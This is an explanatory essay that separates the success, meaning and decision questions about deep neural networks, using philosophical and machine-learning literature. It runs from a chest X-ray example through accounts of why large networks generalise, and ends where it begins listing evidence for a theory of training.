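# The interpretation problem for deep neural networks: why they succeed, what their representations mean, and why they decide as they do

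## Deep neural networks and the three questions behind one label

Writers on artificial intelligence have used the label "interpretation problem" for several different questions about deep neural networks, the programs behind present-day image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. One, the success question, is why networks of a certain kind perform so well on new data, and why one design does so where another fails. Another, the meaning question, is what, if anything, a part of a trained network represents. A third, the decision question, is why a network gave a particular output, such as a diagnosis. Someone who asks this may want the output's causes or its justification. The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in 2018 that people were confusing different questions under this label, and he denied that a single solution could settle them all.

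### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of many small, similar steps. Each step belongs to a unit, which takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more adjustable number and f is often the rectifier, f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The function f looks like a detail, but without it any stack of units would collapse into one big weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

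Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are called "hidden". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the networks of the 1980s and early 1990s typically had one or two hidden layers, while deep networks have from five to several hundred. Engineers fix the network's architecture, the layout of its operations and connections, before training. Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the activations change with each input.

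Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start out random, and the engineers supply training data: examples together with the right answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. For a yes-or-no task the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.7 costs about 0.36 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training program then works out, for every weight, how the loss L would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

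w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives efficiently by working backwards from the output layer. Training repeats the adjustment many thousands of times. Language models learn in much the same way, except that for most of their training the right answer is the next word of an existing text, so nobody has to label the text.

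A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by fitting accidents of those examples, and then fail on other data. Engineers call this overfitting. To check for it, they hold back some of the data as a test set and measure the network's accuracy there. Accuracy on data not used in training is called generalisation, and it is what people usually mean when they call a network successful. The test set often comes from the same source as the training set, though, so a good score does not guarantee accuracy on data from elsewhere.

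Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and activation and still not understand it much better. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), the computer scientist Jason Yosinski uses the example of AlexNet, a well-known network that sorts photographs into categories. Yosinski says that to claim some understanding of AlexNet, you would need some understanding of its 60 million weights.

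### Two architectures

In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. A convolutional network uses fewer weights. It applies a filter, a small grid of perhaps three by three weights, to one small window of the image after another, with the same nine weights each time. If each row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, the weighted sum is 3 on a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright (1) right-hand column. The sum is 0 on a patch of even grey, and −3 on a patch with the bright column on the left, which the rectifier turns into 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges where the image goes from dark to bright, left to right, and produces a map of their positions. Pooling then shrinks the map. The common method, max-pooling, keeps only the largest activation in each small block of neighbours, so an edge can often shift by a pixel without changing the result.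 Another round of filter, rectifier and pooling then works on the maps from the previous round. In a toy example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one round builds lines from edges, the next builds angles from lines, and later rounds build shapes and whole objects, though trained networks are seldom this tidy. A fully connected layer at the end produces the label.

The transformer is the architecture of today's large language models. It treats its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and can be small square patches in an image. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and an operation called attention moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned tables of weights to get three more vectors, the query, the key and the value. It scores the query at one position against the keys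 at the other positions and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It then multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the vector at that position. In matrix form, the sums are softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the shares. In the sentence "The nurse who treated the twins was tired", attention lets the position of "tired" draw heavily on "nurse", six words back. Unlike a convolutional filter, which has fixed weights and covers a small window, attention uses shares that depend on the input and can link distant positions. A transformer runs several attention operations side by side, follows them with a small fully connected network, and repeats these two steps many times.

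### One network, three questions

Suppose a hospital trains a convolutional network on several thousand chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled as showing pneumonia or not, and tests it on a thousand more. The network takes a 150-by-150-pixel greyscale image and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the hospital flags the scan and moves it to the top of the radiologist's pile. Researchers have built many real networks for this job.

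Now suppose that the hospital also trains a fully connected network on the same scans, and it does worse. The success question is why, and it arises even when the gap is small. Saraiva, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Models of Learning to Classify X-ray Images for the Detection of Pneumonia*, got 94.40% accuracy from a convolutional network and 92.16% from a fully connected one on a set of children's X-rays, or about 56 errors per thousand scans against 78. (They mention dropout, a precaution against overfitting that switches off random units during training, only for the convolutional network, so convolution may not account for the whole gap.) One obvious difference is the number of weights. A single unit in the first hidden layer of a fully connected network needs 22,500, one for each pixel, while a filter needs nine. And what the fully connected network learns about a pale patch in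 one corner of the lung does not automatically carry over to the same patch elsewhere, because different weights handle each place. Having fewer weights can't be the whole explanation, since a network with only a dozen would be useless. A proper answer also has to explain why applying the same small filters across the whole image works well for pictures of lungs.

The meaning question is about the internals of the one network that the hospital uses. For example, unit 47 in its last convolutional layer has a high activation on scans with a whitish area low in the lung. Pneumonia fills the air sacs with fluid, which shows up on an X-ray as this kind of area, so unit 47 may represent fluid in the lung. But it may instead respond to any pale blur, whatever the cause, or to some texture that has no name in medicine.

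Yosinski ran into this difficulty with a unit that seemed to respond to faces. Nautilus reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asked how anyone could be certain the unit was detecting faces, since many explanations may fit a complex model. One way to check is to have a program adjust an image pixel by pixel to maximise the unit's activation. With AlexNet, this produces ghostly but recognisable pictures, which seems to favour the face interpretation. But the pictures are recognisable only while a built-in constraint keeps them similar to natural photographs. Without the constraint, the procedure often produces what looks to people like static. The evidence for an interpretation can therefore depend heavily on which inputs the researcher allows, though the static doesn't refute the face interpretation, because nobody feeds the network static in normal use.

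A network gives a man's scan a score of 0.91 and flags it for pneumonia. A list of the several million multiplications behind the score would be a complete explanation in one sense, but it wouldn't help a doctor. The doctor wants to know what in the image made the difference, which might be the pale area at the base of the left lung or a letter that a technician placed in the corner of the film. The doctor also wants to know whether the flag was warranted, which is a separate question because the man may well have pneumonia even if the letter tipped the output. In *Deep Learning* (2019), Buckner finds the same mixture of concerns in the "explainable AI" programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The programme's questions include "Why did you do that?", which is a request for explanation, and "When can I trust you?", which Buckner counts as a matter of justification.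 On his account, the two concerns are in tension.

### Where the distinction comes from

The list of three questions comes from the first footnote of Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The paper is mainly about an old question, how a mind that meets only particular triangles and chairs can arrive at a general idea of either, which Buckner thinks convolutional networks help to answer. He notes in the introduction that most people agree these networks work astonishingly well, but that it has been hard to explain why. In the footnote, he writes that others have raised this question as the "interpretation problem", but have used the label "too broadly and inconsistently to admit of a single solution". Some use it, as he does, to ask why deep convolutional networks succeed where other architectures struggle. Others use it to mean "semantic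 interpretability or decision justification". Buckner takes up only the success question, and his answer is that filtering and pooling together turn images into formats that are increasingly tolerant of changes in position, size and pose.

Buckner does not define the questions in his two-sentence footnote or argue there that they are independent. He introduces the last two with "such as", so he may not have thought the list complete. People use one label for different questions, which is a good reason to doubt that these people are all looking for the same answer, but a discovery about one question might still help settle another.

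He also doesn't name anyone who used the label before him, and a search found no earlier texts that apply the phrase to neural networks. It may have circulated in talks, or he may have had near-synonyms in mind. The complaints behind the label are much older. István Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, quotes the researchers Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, who wrote in 1989 that if you open up a network or a brain, all you can see is "a big pile of goo". Michael McCloskey argued in 1991 that networks should not count as theories of human cognition if nobody could analyse trained networks in detail.

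Berkeley was more hopeful. He and his colleagues had trained a network with ten hidden units to judge 576 simple logical arguments, and recorded each unit's activation on every one. For hidden unit 8, the activations fell into three bands, averaging 0.03 for arguments with "or", 0.11 for "if … then" and 0.82 for "not both … and", so Berkeley interpreted the unit as a detector of logical connectives. This answers the meaning question about as clearly as one could hope, but the network was tiny and the method required an unusual type of unit. Even in this network, other units were harder to interpret. On hidden unit 3, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a band with no identifiable property in common.

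By 2016 some writers had begun to separate the questions. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which includes knowing what each of a model's parameters represents, from "post-hoc" interpretations, which may explain a prediction without revealing how the model works. This distinction is close to the one between the meaning question and the decision question, and it came two years before Buckner's footnote. Also in the summer of 2016, a workshop panel tried to define "interpretability" and, according to Nautilus, each panellist gave a different definition.

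The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, the study of the mind using neural networks, draws a different distinction. It gives general reasons why deep convolutional networks tend to succeed, but grants that their complexity still makes it difficult to explain their decisions in specific cases. Buckner wrote the entry with James Garson, so it isn't independent support for Buckner's distinction, but it states the difference between the success question and the decision question more plainly than the footnote does.

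Other authors group these questions differently. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) covers both the inner workings of a trained network and the way it maps inputs to outputs. It leaves out the broader effort to understand neural networks as a method, which includes most of the success question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "Interpretability Problem", which is nearly Buckner's phrase. They include in it both why a network generalises in the specific way it does and what reusable representations it contains, two questions the survey would separate. They set aside explanations of a network's results that serve a particular task, such as medical diagnosis.

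## How to tell the questions apart

Two people can use the same words to ask different questions. If a radiologist and an engineer both ask "Why did the network flag this scan?", the radiologist may want to know whether to believe it, while the engineer may be looking for a bug. Two why-questions are different if they differ in what the asker wants explained, which alternative the asker has in mind, or what would count as an answer.

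Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. In "Why did the window shatter?", the explanandum is the shattering, and the explanans may be that somebody threw a rock. The contrast is the alternative with which the explanandum is compared. The thickness of the glass might explain why the window shattered rather than cracked, while the thrower's aim would explain why this window shattered rather than the one next door.

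What counts as an answer can vary even when the fact to be explained and the contrast stay the same. By this test, the decision question is two questions, because someone who asks why the network flagged the man's scan rather than passing over it may want a cause of the flag, such as the technician's letter, or a good reason for it, such as fluid in his lung.

The test applies only to questions, though, and different questions can share an answer. A burst pipe, for example, can explain both a wet floor and a high water bill. Researchers have to check case by case whether this happens with neural networks.

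### Räz's five parts

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, offers a way to write down what a question is about. He divides supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples, into five parts:

- S, the system, is the part of the world that the data come from. For the hospital, this is its patients, their lungs and the X-ray machine.
- D, the dataset, is a sample from S: the scans together with the radiologists' labels.
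- F, the function, is the network's complete input-output behaviour, meaning the score it would give to every possible scan.
- M, the model, is the network itself, with its architecture and weights. M computes F.
- O, the optimiser, is the training procedure that adjusts the weights until F fits D.

F and M are easy to confuse. Suppose an engineer swaps units 47 and 48 along with all their connections. Every scan still gets the same score, so F has not changed, but M has, because a different unit now responds to whitish areas in the lung.

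Räz classifies explanations by the type of thing that explains (the explanans) and the type of thing explained (the explanandum), written here as explanans → explanandum. An explanation of a single output, ŷ, that uses the trained network, M, but not its training has the type M → ŷ. Maps that highlight the most influential pixels are usually of this type. If someone cannot inspect the network's internals and studies its behaviour, F, by feeding it new data, D′, the type is {D′, F} → F. An explanation of the network's behaviour that uses both the trained network and its training, O, has the type {M, O} → F.

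Räz borrows the idea from mathematics, where the definition of a function starts by stating the kinds of inputs and outputs it has. Just as this doesn't specify the function, stating the type of an explanation doesn't supply the explanation. For example, one theorem shows that a suitable network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as you like. The theorem connects M with F, but Räz points out that it shows only how a network could possibly compute F; training might never find the right weights.

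The notation helps clear up misunderstandings. Räz considers it ambiguous to say that people affected by a decision don't care about a model's inner workings, because M and O may belong in the explanation even if they aren't what these people want explained. A patient wants ŷ explained, but the explanation may be that most of the pneumonia scans in the training data carried the same technician's letter. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) similarly criticise writers who equate explaining an algorithm with making its decisions interpretable after the fact. The notation also reveals a question missing from Buckner's list. Scientists sometimes use a network to learn about the world, in which case S is what they want to explain and the network is part of the explanation.

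### The questions in Räz's notation

For the success question, the explanandum is the accuracy of F on fresh samples from S. M and O belong in the explanans, and D and S probably do too:

{S, D, M, O} → accuracy of F on new data

Räz expects the explanation to be statistical, perhaps with an added description of the kinds of data that suit these networks. The phenomenon itself is statistical in two ways. One network's accuracy is an average over many inputs, and the success to be explained is how often deep networks reach high accuracy across many datasets. The five parts describe a single trained network, so they fit the success question a little awkwardly.

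In the meaning question, the thing to be explained is a part of M. It is a what-question, but one can rephrase it as a why-question: why does unit 47 count as representing fluid, rather than any pale blur? F alone can't settle this, because networks with very different internals can share the same F. An answer needs D to show which scans activate the unit, and M to show how the unit affects later layers. It also needs S, because the fluid is in the lung, not in the pixel values. The type is therefore {S, D, M} → M. Anyone who thinks a unit's meaning depends on how training shaped it would add O.

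When the decision question is about causes, its type is M → ŷ, and the particular scan is also part of what explains the output. We can add D and O to explain how the network came to treat such scans as it does.

Justification doesn't fit. The arrow stands for "explains", and a complete causal story of the man's score of 0.91 can leave open whether the hospital should have acted on it. One might reply that the scheme already contains a standard, because D includes the radiologists' labels and S includes the fact of whether the man has pneumonia. But these show only whether the output is correct, and a correct output may be a lucky one. They also don't tell the hospital where to put the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would produce fewer false alarms and more missed cases, or at least never the reverse. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed pneumonia is compared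 with ten minutes of a radiologist's time. So justification needs a sixth item, a standard N, which may be medical, legal or moral:

{S, F, N} → the flag was warranted

N is an addition to Räz's scheme, and a fuller account of justification might need M as well. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, recognise the difference, though. They say that the right to an explanation of automated decisions in European data-protection law is arguably aimed at justification, since people affected by a decision want to know the reasons that justify it. They add that giving those reasons still requires some explanation of the decision.

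### Rather than what?

According to Räz, Bas van Fraassen was probably the first philosopher to emphasise, in a 1980 book, that explanations are contrastive. The contrast determines which facts are relevant to the answer. For example, if someone asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" and stresses "Adam", a good answer may be that nobody else was there. If they stress "apple", the answer may be that there was also pie but Adam is on a diet.

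The success question usually contrasts architectures, such as why a convolutional network does better than a fully connected one on the same scans. Nothing the two networks share, including the scans, can explain the difference by itself. Räz also mentions the question of why deep networks perform well instead of overfitting, given that many of them have far more weights than training examples. This question contrasts good and bad results from the same kind of network. By the test above, the success question is therefore also two questions, and an answer that applies equally to every architecture could settle only the second.

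The decision question contrasts outputs or inputs, and the choice matters even for a very simple model. Suppose a program scores scans by the formula

score = 0.6 × paleness + 0.4 × letter

where paleness runs from 0 to 1 and letter is 1 if the technician's letter is present and 0 if not. It flags any scan that scores above 0.5. A man's scan has a paleness of 0.8 and the letter, so it scores 0.88. Why did the program flag it rather than not? Without the letter the score would have been 0.48, so the letter made the difference. Now suppose that the previous patient's scan also had the letter, but a paleness of only 0.1, and scored 0.46. Why did the program flag the man's scan and not hers? This time the letter explains nothing, because both scans have it, and the answer is the paleness. Both answers are true of the same output from the same program.

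Räz doesn't think all explanations are contrastive. With a formula this short, one can answer "Why 0.88?" by writing out the whole calculation, and every contrastive answer follows from it. A deep network has a formula too, but nobody can understand it as a whole, so people rely on particular contrasts instead. Räz also warns that a contrast can hide what most needs scrutiny. Someone who asks which change to a scan would have reversed the decision takes the network for granted, when perhaps the hospital should have used a different model. He suggests that if a simpler model would have been just as accurate, that alone may be grounds to challenge the decision.

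### Other ways of dividing the subject

Several writers have drawn the lines elsewhere. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) come closest to the meaning and decision questions in *Explaining Explanations*. They separate explanations of a network's processing, which answer "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", from explanations of its representations, which answer "What information does the network contain?" They compare processing to a program's execution trace and representations to its data structures. The two require different methods. ResNet, an image classifier, performs about ten billion operations on a single image, so an explanation of its processing has to reduce that number. Its representations are organized into only about a hundred layers, which researchers can study layer by layer or unit by unit. Gilpin and colleagues also distinguish "why" from "why-should",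 but their two main categories do not include justification.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides transparency further into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could do the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for instance whether it will provably settle on a single solution. Decomposability is close to the meaning question, and algorithmic transparency is related to the success question. Simulatability depends mostly on size, so a small neural network may be more transparent in this sense than a huge decision tree.

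Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* starts from scientific computing and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. None of these guarantees the others. Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one the system learns, and that functional transparency covers both. This is a problem for using her division here, because a person can understand gradient descent perfectly without knowing what rule it produced.

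One can also divide opacity, the lack of such knowledge, into two dimensions. Beisbart and Räz observe that nobody can follow a deep network's computations in a reasonable time or knows which features it uses to classify images. Researchers can work on these two problems separately. Particle physicists, for example, have removed the information about one physical quantity at a time from simulated collision data and measured how much a network's accuracy fell. This showed which quantities the network relied on, and the physicists didn't need to know how its weights had changed during training.

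*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adapts the levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for studying vision. Zednik distinguishes what a system does, why it does it, how it does it and where in the hardware this happens, and matches these questions to the people who ask them. In his example of a program that assesses loans, the clerk who enters the data needs to know what goes in and what comes out, the applicant wants to know why, and the engineer wants to know how. He thinks one answers the why-question by pointing to the regularity in the world that the system tracks. For example, he says that a network that reads handwritten digits outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2. This explains what makes the output correct, but doesn't by itself show what caused it. To find the cause, one needs evidence that the network responded to the digit and not to some accidental clue, which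 Zednik tries to supply with a map of the influential pixels.

| Division | What it separates | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Processing and representation | The causal decision question and the meaning question | The success question; justification, apart from a mention of "why-should" |
| *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* | Transparency (of the whole model, its parts or its training) and post-hoc explanation | One can explain a prediction without knowing how the model works | Why one architecture does better than another |
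| Creel | Algorithm, code and particular run | General rules differ from single cases; faults can lie in hardware or input data | What learned parts stand for; why the learned rule is accurate |
| Beisbart and Räz on opacity | Following the computation and knowing which features matter | One can find out what a network relies on without tracing its steps | What a single unit represents; justification |
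| Zednik | What, why, how and where, matched to people's roles | Different people need different knowledge of one system | A clear line between an output's causes and its correctness |

None of these divisions has a separate category for why one architecture succeeds where another fails, or for justification. That does not make them wrong, since they serve other purposes.

### Krishnan's objection

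If the word "interpretability" covers so many things, perhaps there is no interpretability problem. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues for something close to this. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a correct definition of it.
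3. In many cases, people want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.
4. There are ways to reach these ends that don't involve interpreting the algorithm.
5. So people who call the lack of interpretability "the problem" are mistaking one possible solution for the problem, and they overlook other solutions.

Krishnan concludes that, where possible, people should discuss the ends directly. Suppose the hospital worries that its network misses pneumonia more often in women than in men. It can compare the error rates on several thousand scans with known diagnoses without knowing what unit 47 represents.

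The first two premises are strong against the term used on its own, but much weaker against a question that states what is to be explained and what it is contrasted with, such as why a convolutional network made 22 fewer errors per thousand scans than a fully connected one. The third premise fits some questions better than others. People often ask for an explanation when they want justification, which is a goal beyond the explanation itself. But someone who asks why convolution works may simply want to know, as one might want to know why aspirin works. Krishnan's argument therefore supports separating the questions but gives no reason to drop the ones that remain.

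Beisbart and Räz think that Krishnan's conclusion is too hasty. They argue first that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is among the aims of science. They admit that this isn't enough, since scientists try to understand only what they find worth studying. They also argue that interpretability may be useful for all sorts of purposes, as money is. This second argument is stronger, because a comparison of error rates catches only the failures that somebody thought to test for. A hospital that compares error rates for men and women won't find out about the technician's letter. Still, one can accept all this and follow Krishnan's advice to say what the understanding is for. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he holds that opacity is a problem insofar as it may make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its original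 setting or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling, but don't think it is a reason to give up on defining interpretability. They propose a definition that separates interpretation from explanation. On their view, neural networks are already explainable, however complex. Their example is a network that grades breast tissue density from mammograms, which agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories in testing. One can explain any single grade by deducing it from the weights and pixel values, and explain the network's accuracy statistically by citing the training procedure and data that made high accuracy probable. An explanation with more detail may be harder to understand, but it is still an explanation.

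People interpret an explanation by turning it into another one that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. The rule |x| explains all its outputs. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace it with the simpler rule x, which correctly explains the outputs for those inputs but not for negative ones. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation. Other interpretations are approximate, replacing the network's function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs.

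This gives "interpretability" a definite meaning, which answers Krishnan's first premise if one accepts the definition. Beisbart and Räz don't accept it. They call the distinction "rather stipulative" and object that computer scientists want to understand the model and usually have no explanation they want to interpret. Räz also denies that the entire history behind an output would explain it, because nobody could grasp that history. For Erasmus and colleagues, whether someone can grasp an explanation is a matter of understanding and varies from person to person.

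Much of this disagreement depends on which question people have in mind. For a single output, Erasmus and colleagues have a good case. The weights and pixel values imply both the score and what the score would have been on an altered scan, so they contain the answer to "Why flagged rather than not?", though extracting it may take work. But when the question is why a network succeeds, knowing that a certain training procedure and dataset made high accuracy probable doesn't explain why another architecture would have done worse with both. Simplifying that explanation wouldn't help, because it leaves out the comparison between architectures.

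## Why very large networks generalise at all

Many deep networks have more weights than training examples and can fit every example exactly, even when labels are wrong. They often do well on new data, although the textbook view was long that a model which fits its training data this closely has overfitted and will probably do badly. This puzzle arises for both convolutional and fully connected networks, so solving it wouldn't explain why one does better than the other.

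### The classical account

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematics of learning from examples, assumes that training data and new data come independently from the same source. It defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a function's training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error, the chance that it gets a new example wrong.

For a single function chosen in advance, the gap is usually small, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is usually about right. But training chooses a function after looking at the examples, and with enough functions to choose from, one of them will fit by luck. Classical bounds therefore depend on capacity, which measures how flexibly a whole class of functions can fit data. One such measure is the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can divide into two groups in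 every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. With n examples, the bound holds with high probability and has the form

true error ≤ training error + constant × √(d log n / n)

If we ignore the constant, the formula limits the gap to about 4 percentage points when d is 100 and there are a million examples. With the same number of examples and a d of 10 million, the limit is nearly 1,200 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

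Capacity depends on more than the number of weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, capacity tends to grow with the number of weights. The classical advice was to keep the network small or to use regularisation, which accepts a somewhat worse fit to the training data in return for a simpler function. The guarantee doesn't cover a large network trained without regularisation, but such a network may still generalise. The success of huge networks is therefore consistent with the theory, though the theory doesn't explain it.

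### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little the classical explanation applies. They replaced the true labels of standard image collections with random ones and trained several ordinary architectures on the result, keeping the networks' size, settings and training method the same. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although the labels had no relation to the images. One of the collections was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten equally common classes. On its test images, the networks trained on random labels were wrong about 90% of the time, which is no better than chance. With the true labels, networks of the same design had low error on both the training and the test images.

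The networks fitted the random labels, so training must reach more than a small and simple part of what they could compute, and their effective capacity can't be low. Random labels lengthen training by only a small constant factor, according to the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018). The classical explanation also fails if it appeals to regularisation, because when Zhang and colleagues switched off three common regularisers, the networks still did well on naturally labelled images, though slightly worse than before.

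Noisy labels make the difficulty greater. Suppose that 10% of the labels on a hospital's scans are wrong at random, in both the training data and any new data, so that even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of them. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%. The gap between the two is at least 10 points however many scans the network trains on, so no valid bound on the gap can shrink towards zero. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2018 about kernel machines, an older method that can also fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, so the puzzle is not limited to deep learning. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) extends the puzzle to linear models, and concludes that low capacity can be sufficient for generalisation on a given problem but is never necessary.

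### Double descent

In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described how test error changes as a model grows. The error first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. This classical U-shaped curve peaks around the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, the error falls again, sometimes below the bottom of the U. They found this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks and in methods based on decision trees.

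A linear model shows how extra weights can help. If the model has one input, equal to 1, and one training example with a target of 1, only a weight of 1 fits. With a second input, also equal to 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit, such as 1 and 0, or 7 and −6. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally and ends at 0.5 and 0.5, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. With ten such inputs, it gives each a weight of 0.1, and the sum of squares drops from 1 to 0.1. At the threshold, training can reach only the one solution that fits, even if its weights are very large, whereas past the threshold many solutions fit and training finds one with small weights.

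Not everybody accepts the double descent curve. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a 2023 analysis by Alicia Curth and others, who measured capacity by the effective number of parameters and found the usual U-shaped curve instead of a second descent. That analysis covered several older methods but not deep networks.

### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that any of this requires a new theory. He notes that double descent goes back at least to 1989. He explains generalisation by what he calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that a learner can allow every function, however complicated, as long as it is biased towards simple ones among those that fit the data.

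His example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰. Training minimises the misfit plus a penalty of 2ʲ times the square of the weight on xʲ. A weight of 1 on x adds 2 to the penalty, while the same weight on x¹⁰ adds 1,024. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty favours a straight line over the countless wigglier curves that would also fit. If the data are pure noise, the model uses the heavily penalised higher-order terms and fits the noise too. The polynomial, a well-understood model, thus behaves as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

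Wilson also argues that an old kind of bound covers these cases. For error rates, it is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here h is the trained function and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. P(h) is h's share of a total weight of 1, divided among all possible functions before anyone sees the data. The proof first bounds each function separately. The chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). If we choose t for each function so that this bound equals P(h) × δ, the chances add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for every function, including whichever one training selects. Functions with a large share get a tight guarantee, however many others get a loose one.

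One can give the larger shares to functions with short descriptions. If a computer file of C bits is enough to specify h, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With a million training examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits has a gap of at most 18.6 percentage points. The bound reaches 100 points, and so stops limiting the gap, at around 2.9 million bits, or 360 kilobytes. At a billion bits it is about 1,860 points. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits, so it must shrink at least elevenfold before the bound is useful.

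A network that fits random labels can't have a short description, because there are 10ⁿ ways to label n images with ten classes and nearly all of them take about 3.3 bits per image to specify. With a description of 3.3n bits, the formula bounds the gap at 107 percentage points for any n, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. The bound can still be informative for the real labels, whereas a bound based on capacity is the same for both.

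Such bounds can also be informative in practice. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) bounded the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. Early bounds applied to a specially compressed version of the network, but Wilson says that such versions often perform nearly as well as the original, and that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights don't need this compression.

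It is less clear why trained networks compress so well. Wilson's best guess involves flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Such weights can be stored with less precision, and flat solutions may make up a larger share of all the solutions that fit as a network grows. If so, the training method matters less than people think. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew weights at random until the loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way. Random guessing is far too slow for large networks, so this leaves open how much gradient descent contributes to their generalisation. Wilson calls the stronger compression of larger models an open question.

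### Does simplicity explain it?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that accounts like Wilson's have a gap. In classical theory, one can prove that a low-capacity class of functions has a small generalisation gap without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer accounts, training selects a simple individual function, where "simple" may mean smooth, having small weights, or having a short description. They know of no theorem showing that such functions generalise better regardless of the problem. They suspect that the word "simplicity" disguises a substantial assumption as a familiar rule of method.

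Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that Wilson's bound is not such a theorem, because it is tight only if a function that compresses well also fits the data, and whether one exists depends on the problem. This seems right, but the bound is still useful. Once someone has trained a network, compressed it and measured its training error, the guarantee follows without any further assumption about simplicity. The bound doesn't explain why compressible networks fit photographs and X-rays. Part of the answer must lie in the structure of the data, as Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*.

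They also object that the length of a description depends on the language. Wilson points out that a compiler can translate between programming languages and adds at most some kilobytes, which he considers negligible next to terabytes of data. That isn't always so. In the case with a million examples and 100,000 bits, ten extra kilobytes would raise the limit on the gap from 18.6 points to about 25.

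The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* raises a more basic doubt about whether bounds can explain anything. A bound is a mathematical truth, so no experiment could refute it, and many of the quantities in published bounds turned out to be useless for predicting which of two networks would do better. For some quantities, networks with higher values, and so looser bounds, even tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. This is a strong objection to loose bounds and a weaker one to Lotfi and colleagues' figure, though an upper limit on the error still doesn't explain how training found such a good solution.

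### A science of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want that account. They think the idea of a bias towards simple functions captures something important, but that nobody will find out how it arises without studying training closely. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics", on the model of physics, and offer five strands of evidence for it:

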